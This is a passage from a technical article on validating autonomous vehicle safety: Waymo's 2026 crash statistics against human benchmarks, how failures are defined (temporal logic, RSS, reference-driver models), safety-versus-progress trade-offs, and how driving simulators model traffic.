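The problem also gets worse as cars get safer. To estimate a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see about 96 failures. For the car in the pedestrian example, that takes about 3 million step-outs. If engineers halve the car's collision rate, the tester needs about 6 million.

Liu and Feng focus mainly on training, where the same thing happens. If only a small fraction p of the training examples bear on safety, the rest add noise to the average that guides the network's learning. They prove that, under certain assumptions, discarding the irrelevant examples reduces the variance of that average by a factor of at least 1/p. If p were 3.2 in 100,000, the factor would be over 30,000. This is a strong argument for concentrating on dangerous situations, provided that someone can identify them.

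A 2024 paper described driving the hundreds of millions of miles needed for validation as impractical. One company has now driven that far, but it did so by running a taxi service.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

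| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 183, 80 and 3), taking the human benchmark as exact. They cover only chance variation, so they would be just as narrow if the benchmark were badly wrong.

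The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by crash type. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The numbers are 93 and 7 for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 65 and 9 for those that injured cyclists. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, of which human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88. Those 88 are nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

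The newest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists for this comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at the company, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo summarises its results as 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The newer figures, from almost five times the distance, are 93%, 86% and 96%. None of the reductions shrank as the miles accumulated, which suggests that the early results were not just luck.

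*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports a comparison by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymos than for human drivers in the same areas and years. Police-reportable crashes include many minor ones, and earlier work by Waymo found a smaller reduction for minor crashes than for injuries.

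### How the human benchmark works

Waymo takes its human crash rates from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It then makes two adjustments that greatly affect the result.

One adjustment to the human benchmark is for location. In a made-up example, a city has 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the outskirts. If human drivers do 30% of their driving downtown, their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5.2, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of streets. Waymo applies this idea to a grid of small areas, weighting each by the miles its fleet drives there.

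The adjustment is reasonable, and without it the comparison would be unfair to Waymo. It also makes the overall result depend heavily on a few places. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had, so an error in its benchmark would change the overall result. In Los Angeles, where the benchmark is 2.49, the reduction is 65%.

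The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. Autonomous vehicle operators have to report even minor contact, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes among human drivers are never reported to police. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for this. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

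The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether the rates count crashes or crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and the national figures for 2022 come to 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

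### Serious injuries and deaths

The road data are now ample for injuries and airbag deployments. For serious injuries, 271 million miles are enough only because the difference is so large, about 3 crashes against a benchmark of 58. That estimate rests on very few crashes and may miss recent ones, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" and doesn't count it as a serious-injury crash until a police report confirms the severity. One late report would raise the count from three to four and lower the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

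Deaths are another matter. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 1.10, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the distance in the zero-failure test. With no deaths at all, the fleet would only just fail to show that it was no worse than average, and with one, its upper limit would be 1.75 per 100 million miles. (The national rate is only a stand-in, since it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.)

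Waymo may be able to show by the end of 2027 that its death rate is lower than the national one. If its true rate were 80% lower, it would have an 87% chance of showing a difference after 572 million miles. It drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 572 million at the end of 2027. In 2016 a comparison of deaths looked centuries away, partly because Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars and considered an improvement of only 20%.

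Waymo cites a simulation of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This may well be good evidence, but unlike a count of real miles, it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Other operators and Tesla

Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the distance driven, but few operators publish how far their vehicles have driven without a human driver. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires all operators to report their crashes, but those reports alone aren't enough to calculate a rate. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types, using 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. Matching data on human drivers covers 2021 to 2024. In those years, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large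 for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

Jang also compared how often vehicles struck others in rear-end crashes with how often they were struck. For human drivers taken together, the ratio is 1, since each such crash has one vehicle in each role. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, meaning that other vehicles ran into them from behind about eight times as often as the reverse. That fits Waymo's comparatively poor result for rear-end crashes, but the software may still be partly at fault, because a car that brakes abruptly will also get hit from behind more often. Jang found no sign of this in how often the vehicles were already stationary when hit, but this is a weak test because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving on impact.

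These results are mostly about Waymo. Operators fill in the federal form differently, and under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of "driverless", 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's. Under the looser definition, the rear-end ratio without Waymo was 0.14, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45. An older comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), found that driverless cars from Cruise, a former rival, had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's. Each company had driven only about a million miles there or less, but the difference is a reason not to apply Waymo's record to other companies.

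Tesla opened its robotaxi service in June 2025, after the end of Jang's comparison period. Its federal reports, like those of other operators, give the number of crashes but not the miles driven, so a low number could mean safe cars or few miles. In Tesla's much larger fleet of privately owned cars, a human driver normally supervises the software and can take over, so the crash record while the software is driving reflects the performance of both. To compare Tesla with Waymo, a researcher would need the number of miles Tesla's cars drove without a human supervisor, by city and type of road, and every crash on those miles.

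### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies of Waymo. They have published the mileage, the method and the identification number of every crash report they counted, so anyone can redo the calculations, and the IIHS result is in the same direction. But outside researchers still depend on crash reports that the operator wrote. Jang used a language model to classify these reports from their written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded on the form showed that the autonomous vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang attributes this to the model following the operator's framing. Waymo's own comparison relies mainly on the form's fixed fields and on police reports, which are less open to such framing.

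Another objection is that about half of driverless crashes happen with no passenger aboard, so fewer people can be injured. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 44% of those with a passenger aboard. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag result is the better answer because it shows the same 82% reduction and isn't affected by empty seats.

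Empty seats and unreported crashes together seem very unlikely to explain Waymo's lower injury rate. By a rough calculation, if all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as those with a passenger did in Jang's data, its injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67. That is still 59% below a benchmark with no correction for under-reporting. Both the higher injury rate and the uncorrected benchmark are deliberately harsh assumptions.

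The choice of comparison drivers is harder to settle. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or driving a car with old brakes. It argues that this measures the effect of adding its cars to traffic as it is now, which is true. But a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace professional drivers might want a comparison with sober professionals in modern cars. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing that share from the 2025 rate, with mileage unchanged, would lower the rate to about 0.65 and lengthen the zero-failure test to over 460 million miles.

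Mileage is again the obstacle, because police records show how many drunk drivers crashed but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk. Waymo also says that no public source covers ride-hailing drivers across all these outcomes. Insurance records partly get around the problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, and it does not settle how Waymo compares with sober drivers.

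The zero-failure bound depends on how far the fleet has driven, not on how far everybody else has. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety is therefore mistaken about the statistics when it complains, as The Verge Today reports, that Waymo has covered only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. A complaint about variety would be fair, because none of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, and extra miles in Phoenix won't show how the cars handle it.

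### A fleet that changes during the count

The formula 3/n assumes that every mile has the same failure probability. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, including some that it recalled in 2025 and 2026, and from an expanding mix of cities. In the three months after the end of March 2026, its total grew by 23%, from about 221 million miles, and its mileage in Atlanta grew by 60%.

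Waymo responds that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few in each group, and that researchers routinely pool different products when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Both points are correct, and pooling is a sensible way to measure the whole service's record so far. The overall reductions have also been steady. Since about 170 million miles, the reduction Waymo reports has gone from 92% to 95% for serious-injury crashes and from 83% to 82% for airbag crashes, and has stayed at 82% for injury crashes.

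However, a pooled average gives very little information about the newest version. Suppose the last 20 million miles had come from a release with twice the usual rate of injury crashes. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the headline reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. An analyst who looked at those 20 million miles separately would probably notice, because they would contain about 27 injury crashes instead of 13. For serious injuries, the expected number would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, a difference too small to detect.

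### Before release

A new policy has no road record, and collecting one exposes the public to any flaws in the policy. Just to show that a new policy causes serious-injury crashes no more often than human drivers, whose rate is 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Its whole fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week and could finish in almost four weeks, but the policy would already be carrying passengers in every city. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about eight months, and it would need more than 12 years to show the same for deaths. If the engineers changed the policy during that time, they would have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

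Developers usually put a trained person behind the wheel during testing. This protects the public but prevents a direct measurement of how often the policy would crash, because each time the driver takes over, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the policy would have caused a crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside test driving, including simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain. Waymo describes its crash record as a check, made after release, on the process it used to decide that the software was safe enough. It does not use the record to approve new software.

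## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before a developer can approve software based on simulated drives, someone has to decide which drives count as failures. After a real crash, police officers, insurers and injured people do much of this work. A simulator produces only trajectories, and a computer has to sort thousands of them using a rule that people wrote beforehand.

The simplest test is whether the car touched another road user, but even this requires choosing which contacts count. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software's response to other people's sudden mistakes. The tests exclude collisions in which another vehicle hits only the rear of the car, and any that happen while the car is standing still. Kusano and colleagues argue that these exclusions cannot change the result, because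 they compare the software with a model of a human driver and both would be hit in these cases.

Not counting a rear-end crash as the car's failure is reasonable if the car was waiting at a traffic light, but less so if it braked harder than it needed to and was hit from behind. Kusano and colleagues exclude these follow-on crashes from their test because including them would require predicting what the driver behind does. Rear-end crashes are common in Waymo's road record, so this leaves a lot for other tests to cover.

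### Near misses and hard impacts

In the pedestrian example, a yes-or-no test gives the same result whether the pedestrian steps out 50 m or 19 m ahead. Graded measures distinguish the two cases and help a search program detect whether it is getting closer to a failure.

| Step-out distance | Collision | Smallest gap | Shortest time to collision | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | no | 32 m | 3.7 s | – |
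| 19 m | no | 1 m | 0.6 s | – |
| 17 m | yes | 0 | 0 | 3.5 m/s |
| 10 m | yes | 0 | 0 | 9.8 m/s |

The smallest gap, or miss distance, is the easiest of these to compute, but it leaves out speed. Driving past a person one metre away is normal at walking pace in a car park but alarming at 50 km/h.

Time to collision takes speed into account by dividing the gap by the closing speed. The result is the time until contact if both road users keep their present speeds. If the pedestrian steps out 19 m ahead, the lowest time to collision is 0.6 s, reached when the car has slowed to 3.5 m/s with 2 m left. Because the measure assumes constant speeds, it can miss danger. A car driving 2 m behind another on a motorway at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it will crash if the car in front brakes.

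Once a collision has happened, its severity matters most. Waymo estimates the probability that someone suffers a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. For pedestrians, the estimate depends on impact speed. Kusano and colleagues count a serious-injury event when this probability reaches 5% in a collision between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, and 1.5% for a child. The threshold for a child is lower because the injury model ignores age and because the lower part of the car is more likely to hit a child.

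Such thresholds can hide harm. Ten collisions that each carry a 9% risk of seriously injuring an adult pedestrian count as zero serious-injury events, although on average they would seriously injure 0.9 people. Adding up the probabilities avoids this problem, and Waymo's researchers did so in their study of fatal crashes in Chandler.

### Rules about time

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events. For example, a car must stay behind the line while the light is red, or reach its destination within a certain time. Testers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language that combines conditions on measured quantities with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. *ScenicRules* (2026),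 a driving benchmark whose specifications combine several objectives, also uses the language.

A computer can check a rule in this form, and it can also calculate a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the rule or breaks it. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) sets out the calculation:

- A basic condition has the form "some quantity ≥ 0", and its score is the value of that quantity.
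- "Not A" has the score of A with the sign reversed.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score that A has at any time in the stated interval, and "eventually A" takes the highest.

Suppose the car in the pedestrian example must always stay at least 1 m from the pedestrian. The basic condition is gap − 1 ≥ 0. When the pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead, the values of gap − 1 at half-second steps are 49, 43, 37.75, 34, 31.75 and 31 m. Because the condition must always hold, the robustness score is the lowest of these values, 31 m.

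If the pedestrian steps out 18.5 m ahead, the car stops half a metre away and the score is −0.5, so the drive now counts as a failure even though the car touched nobody. Requiring this one metre of space raises the failure probability from 3.2 to 5.3 in 100,000 step-outs, with no change to the car or the street. A failure probability therefore means little without the exact rule that defines failure.

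Combining rules can make the score harder to interpret. Suppose the car must also slow to below 1 m/s at some point within 2.5 s, and it comes to a complete stop. This rule scores 1, and so do the two rules together, because "and" takes the lower value. The combined score leaves out the 31 m margin, even though a distance can't be meaningfully compared with a speed. Testers can rescale each quantity by its range but, as Corso and colleagues point out, they may not know the range in advance.

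The score also measures only one kind of margin, which *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) calls spatial robustness. The paper distinguishes this from temporal robustness, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without breaking the rule. For the pedestrian 50 m ahead, a comparable figure is 2.6 s, which is how much later the car could start braking and still stop a metre away.

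A rule written in logic is unambiguous but can still be wrong. For example, the Tartu policy that drove round the end of the stop line would have satisfied the formula "always, if the light is red, the car does not cross the stop line".

### A formula for following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that covers dangerous situations as well as collisions. The rules were developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and start from five common-sense principles: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

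For one car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- **v_r** and **v_f**: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- **ρ**: the rear car's response time
- **a_accel**: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- **b_min**: the least the rear car will brake afterwards
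- **b_max**: the most the front car might brake

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance if it speeds up until it responds and then brakes only as hard as it has to. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes as hard as the model allows.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 12 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², like the car in the pedestrian example, and it might accelerate at 2 m/s² before responding. The front car might brake at 8 m/s². Then

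d_min = 6 + 0.25 + 14.08 − 9 = 11.3 m

At a gap of 5 m, the time to collision would be infinite because the speeds are equal, but under RSS the situation is dangerous. The rear car hasn't necessarily failed, since another driver may have just cut in. RSS requires the rear car to make a proper response. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a_accel. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped. A tester can check every moment of a simulated drive against this rule.

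Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds in this way will never hit the car in front. The car sets off at a safe distance, so a crash can't happen until the distance has become unsafe. When it does, the formula guarantees enough room to brake, so the dangerous period ends without contact, either at a safe distance or at a standstill. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, and confirmed that there are no collisions along the direction of travel.

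The guarantee depends on the front car never braking harder than b_max and never reversing. The rear car has to measure speeds and distances correctly, respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 13.1 m, and a gap of 11.3 m may end in a crash even if the rear car's driver or software makes no mistake.

The main criticism, made in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), is that road conditions vary so much, and a car has so little information about them, that it is hard to guarantee safety while still letting the car drive normally. If a wet patch cuts the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² while the front car still has good grip, the safe gap grows from 11.3 to 18.4 m. A car that always kept the larger gap would be safer, but in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

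Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that the front car's maximum braking is unknown, and that assuming the worst would mean treating every moving car as stationary. They propose that regulators set reasonable values, with separate ones for rain, ice and snow, so that everyone knows which assumptions a driver may make. This settles who is responsible when an assumption fails, which a regulator can reasonably want, but it doesn't prevent the crash. The 2019 paper suggests dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, each with its own values, but the car may still select the wrong set for the road it is on.

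### What an attentive human would have done

Another way to judge a collision is to put a simulated human driver in the car's place and see whether the human avoids it. Waymo's main model for this is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who always watches the danger, which no real driver does all the time.

Response time is the hard part because dangers on real roads often develop gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that there is often no clear moment to "start the clock". Waymo's researchers therefore start it when another road user first does something surprising, and mark a second point when the danger has become plain. The less time passes between the two, the faster the model responds. They fitted this relationship to crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road.

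*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the rest of the model. Once the simulated driver starts braking, its deceleration rises rapidly, up to 8.3 m/s². The researchers simulate braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and Waymo's tests use whichever has the best outcome. This favours the simulated human, since a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

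Scanlon and colleagues replayed 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance, but injury risk was lower with the software than with NIEON in every conflict.

To approve software, Waymo groups its test scenarios by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the software must not have more collisions or more serious-injury events than NIEON, so a good result with cars can't make up for a bad one with pedestrians. Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result is a pass or a fail and doesn't estimate a crash rate.

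The assumed response time can determine whether a collision counts as a failure. If NIEON responded after 1 s in the pedestrian example and only braked, it would need 22.3 m to stop. The car needs 18 m, so it would never hit a pedestrian whom NIEON would have avoided. If NIEON responded after 0.5 s, it would need only 16.3 m and would avoid 1.9 of the car's 3.2 collisions per 100,000 step-outs. Both response times are invented. Waymo sets a stricter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

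NIEON also starts from the speed and position the tested car had when the conflict began, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. This became a public dispute in 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. She had run out between stopped vehicles and reported minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone.

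Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and claims that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, responds that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route.

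Both may be right, because they are judging different parts of the drive. A rough calculation supports Koopman's point that the driving before the emergency matters. If the car braked steadily from 17 mph and hit the girl at 6 mph, the same braking would have stopped it in that distance from just under 16 mph. So at 15 mph, the limit in the zone next to the crash site, the car would probably have stopped in time.

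In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD ("reference driver"), which can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and acts before any conflict. In principle, this would fill the gap. So far, the claims about ReD come from Waymo itself. Several Waymo employees worked on *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the research on which ReD is based, and the company partly funded their partners at Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test it. In law, the comparison is usually with a "competent and careful" driver.

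### Unavoidable crashes and harmless violations

"Never crash" is not a usable requirement, as workshop slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America point out, and the exceptions are hard to write down. A car waiting in a queue can't prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about a car boxed in on a motorway, and add that a car can avoid such situations only by staying parked.

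Scanlon and colleagues distinguish the road user who starts a conflict with a surprising action from the one who has to respond. This distinction is separate from legal fault. A policy that starts conflicts needs a different fix from one that responds to them too slowly, but a single collision count combines the two problems.

A collision described as "unavoidable" is usually unavoidable only from the speed the car was already doing. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, a car travelling at 12 m/s can't stop in time, but at 8 m/s it needs only 9.3 m. A team that removes unavoidable collisions from its results before looking at the speeds will miss cases where the car could have stopped if it had been driving more slowly.

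Testers also need to count harm and rule-breaking separately. Running a red light at an empty junction, or passing a stopped school bus when no child is near, hurts nobody, but the same behavior could cause harm when someone is there. These violations also happen far more often than crashes, so they give testers early evidence of a fault. Sometimes, though, the car should break a rule. In an example on Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page, an object suddenly appears in front of the car, which should cross a lane line to avoid it if it can do so without causing another crash. A specification therefore has to rank its rules, so that testers don't record a failure when the car is right to break a lower-ranked one.

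### Safety against progress

A car that never moves breaks none of these rules, so a specification also needs at least one rule about getting somewhere.

A rule that the car must reach its goal is harder to test without a deadline. No recording can disprove "the car eventually arrives", because the car might still arrive after the recording ends, whereas a single simulated crash disproves "the car never hits anyone". Corso and colleagues give an example with a deadline, in which the vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

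Safety and progress then conflict. Suppose the row of parked vans in the pedestrian example is 120 m long, and the engineers can choose how fast the car passes it. Everything else stays the same.

| Speed (m/s) | Time to pass the vans (s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Collisions per 100,000 step-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 9.3 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 12 | 13.3 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 10 | 18 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 8.6 | 23.3 | 43 |
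| 16 | 7.5 | 29.3 | 490 |

Plotting the last column against the time to pass the vans gives a trade-off curve with a very uneven slope. Slowing from 16 to 14 m/s adds about one second and prevents roughly 450 collisions per 100,000 step-outs, while slowing from 10 to 8 m/s adds three seconds and prevents about 0.2.

All five speeds are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. The gentler policy, which brakes at 4.5 m/s², is not Pareto-optimal, because at 12 m/s it passes the vans in the same 10 s as the harder-braking policy but hits more people. Engineers could therefore discard it without deciding how much a second is worth. If they added passenger comfort as a third measure, it would become Pareto-optimal because it brakes more softly.

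*Policy Validation* draws such curves for its aircraft example, where greater safety means more changes in the advice given to pilots. It assigns a penalty of θ to a collision and 1 − θ to a change of advice, then computes the best policy for many values of θ between 0 and 1. With θ close to 1, the aircraft are very safe but the advice changes often, and with θ near 0, the system gives no advice. The chapter also tests a simple rule that issues advice whenever the other aircraft is closer than a set height and time. For every setting of this rule, some optimised policy is safer and changes its advice less often. A comparison at a single setting could easily have missed this, because either method can look safer if its engineers let it change its advice more often.

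The curve rules out bad policies, but people still have to choose among the good ones. If a city accepted at most one collision per 100,000 step-outs, the car could pass the vans at about 11 m/s, which would take 0.8 s longer than at 12 m/s.

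## Building the simulated test and checking it against the road

The collision rates for the car passing the parked vans are accurate only if the real car brakes at 6 m/s² and real people step out at distances that follow the bell curve. A full driving simulator contains thousands of such assumptions about its starting scenes, the other road users, the car's movement and the sensor data.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, runs each part of the simulation as a separate program. A renderer produces the images that the car's cameras would record. The driving policy uses them to plan a path, a controller converts the path into steering and braking, and a physics program works out where the car ends up. A traffic program moves the other road users, and the renderer draws the next images from the car's new position.

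### Where the scenarios come from

The first step is to choose a situation to simulate, most often from a recorded drive. Engineers extract the road layout and the movements of everyone nearby from the sensor log. These logs contain details nobody would think to invent, but very few dangerous situations. AlpaSim came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving. NVIDIA's full dataset covers 1,727 hours in 25 countries. At an average of 40 km/h, that is about 69,000 km. American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so at that rate human drivers would have, on average, one crash in twelve datasets of this size.

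Crash reconstructions contain more danger. Researchers use police reports, measurements at the scene and any data stored in the vehicles to work out the paths road users took before impact, though the exact timing often remains uncertain. Records of human crashes also won't include mistakes that only software makes, such as driving round the end of a stop line to avoid a penalty.

An engineer can also write a parameterised scenario, which is a scene with adjustable numbers. In the pedestrian example, the only parameter is the step-out distance. A parameterised scenario can produce any number of tests, but it leaves out whatever the engineer didn't think of. The pedestrian in that example never waits for a fast car to pass and never jumps back. The engineer also has to supply the probability of each distance, whereas a large set of ordinary drives gives some indication of how often things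 happen.

### Other road users

The easiest way to add traffic to the simulation is replay, in which every other car, cyclist and pedestrian repeats its movements from the log. These movements are realistic, but none of the other road users respond to the tested car, which becomes a problem as soon as the policy does something the recorded driver didn't do.

For example, the recorded driver might have passed the vans at 12 m/s with another car 15 m behind. In the simulator, the policy detects movement between two vans and brakes at 6 m/s², stopping in 2 s and 12 m. The replayed car behind continues at 12 m/s and covers 24 m in that time, which reduces the gap to 3 m. It hits the tested car a quarter of a second later. A real driver who took a second to respond and then braked equally hard would have stopped 3 m short, so the simulated collision is a false failure.

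Replay can also hide a failure. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the car merge, the replayed driver will slow down at the same moment even if the policy being tested pushes in without signalling. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, which describes a public benchmark of traffic models, gives this inability to respond as the reason for building better models. Replay is still common, even in closed-loop tests. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests its policy in AlpaSim with all other road users on replay, and *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) does the same in a simulator that generates the camera images. *Beyond the Benchmark* starts each test only 1.2 s before the critical event, which leaves the car little time to depart from the recording.

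Reactive traffic models let other road users respond. A standard one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here, a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver prefers, s the gap to the car ahead, and s\* the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. The formula would have stopped the car behind from driving into the tested one. But it doesn't cover steering, so these cars can't swerve, edge over or cut in. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, uses this model in its reactive mode. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that the model can make surrounding cars behave unnaturally.

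*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The scores below, out of 100, show how much this changes the results.

| Who drives the tested car | Random scenes, rule-based traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
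| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

On the hard scenes, the rule-based planner leads by 15 points in rule-based traffic but trails by six in learned traffic. The policies are the same in both cases, so a team's choice between them would depend on the traffic model.

The human's own drive scores much better in the learned traffic, which suggests that this traffic is more believable but doesn't prove it. The replayed human can't react either, so the drive will score well in any traffic that stays close to the recording. The score doesn't show how the learned cars respond to a policy that does something unusual.

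Sim Agents measures the realism of the traffic itself. A traffic model receives one second of recorded history and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with movements for every car, pedestrian and cyclist. For each quantity, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or time to collision, a program builds a histogram from the 32 versions and uses it to estimate the likelihood of the real outcome. If a car was really driving at 9 m/s at some moment, and it is in the same speed band in 24 of the 32 versions, the likelihood is about 0.75. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods.

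A crude model in which everyone keeps a constant velocity scores 0.40, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), whose own model scores 0.71. The highest result on Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party list, is 0.786 for a model named SMART-R1. (Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* page confirms that the leaderboard still accepts entries.)

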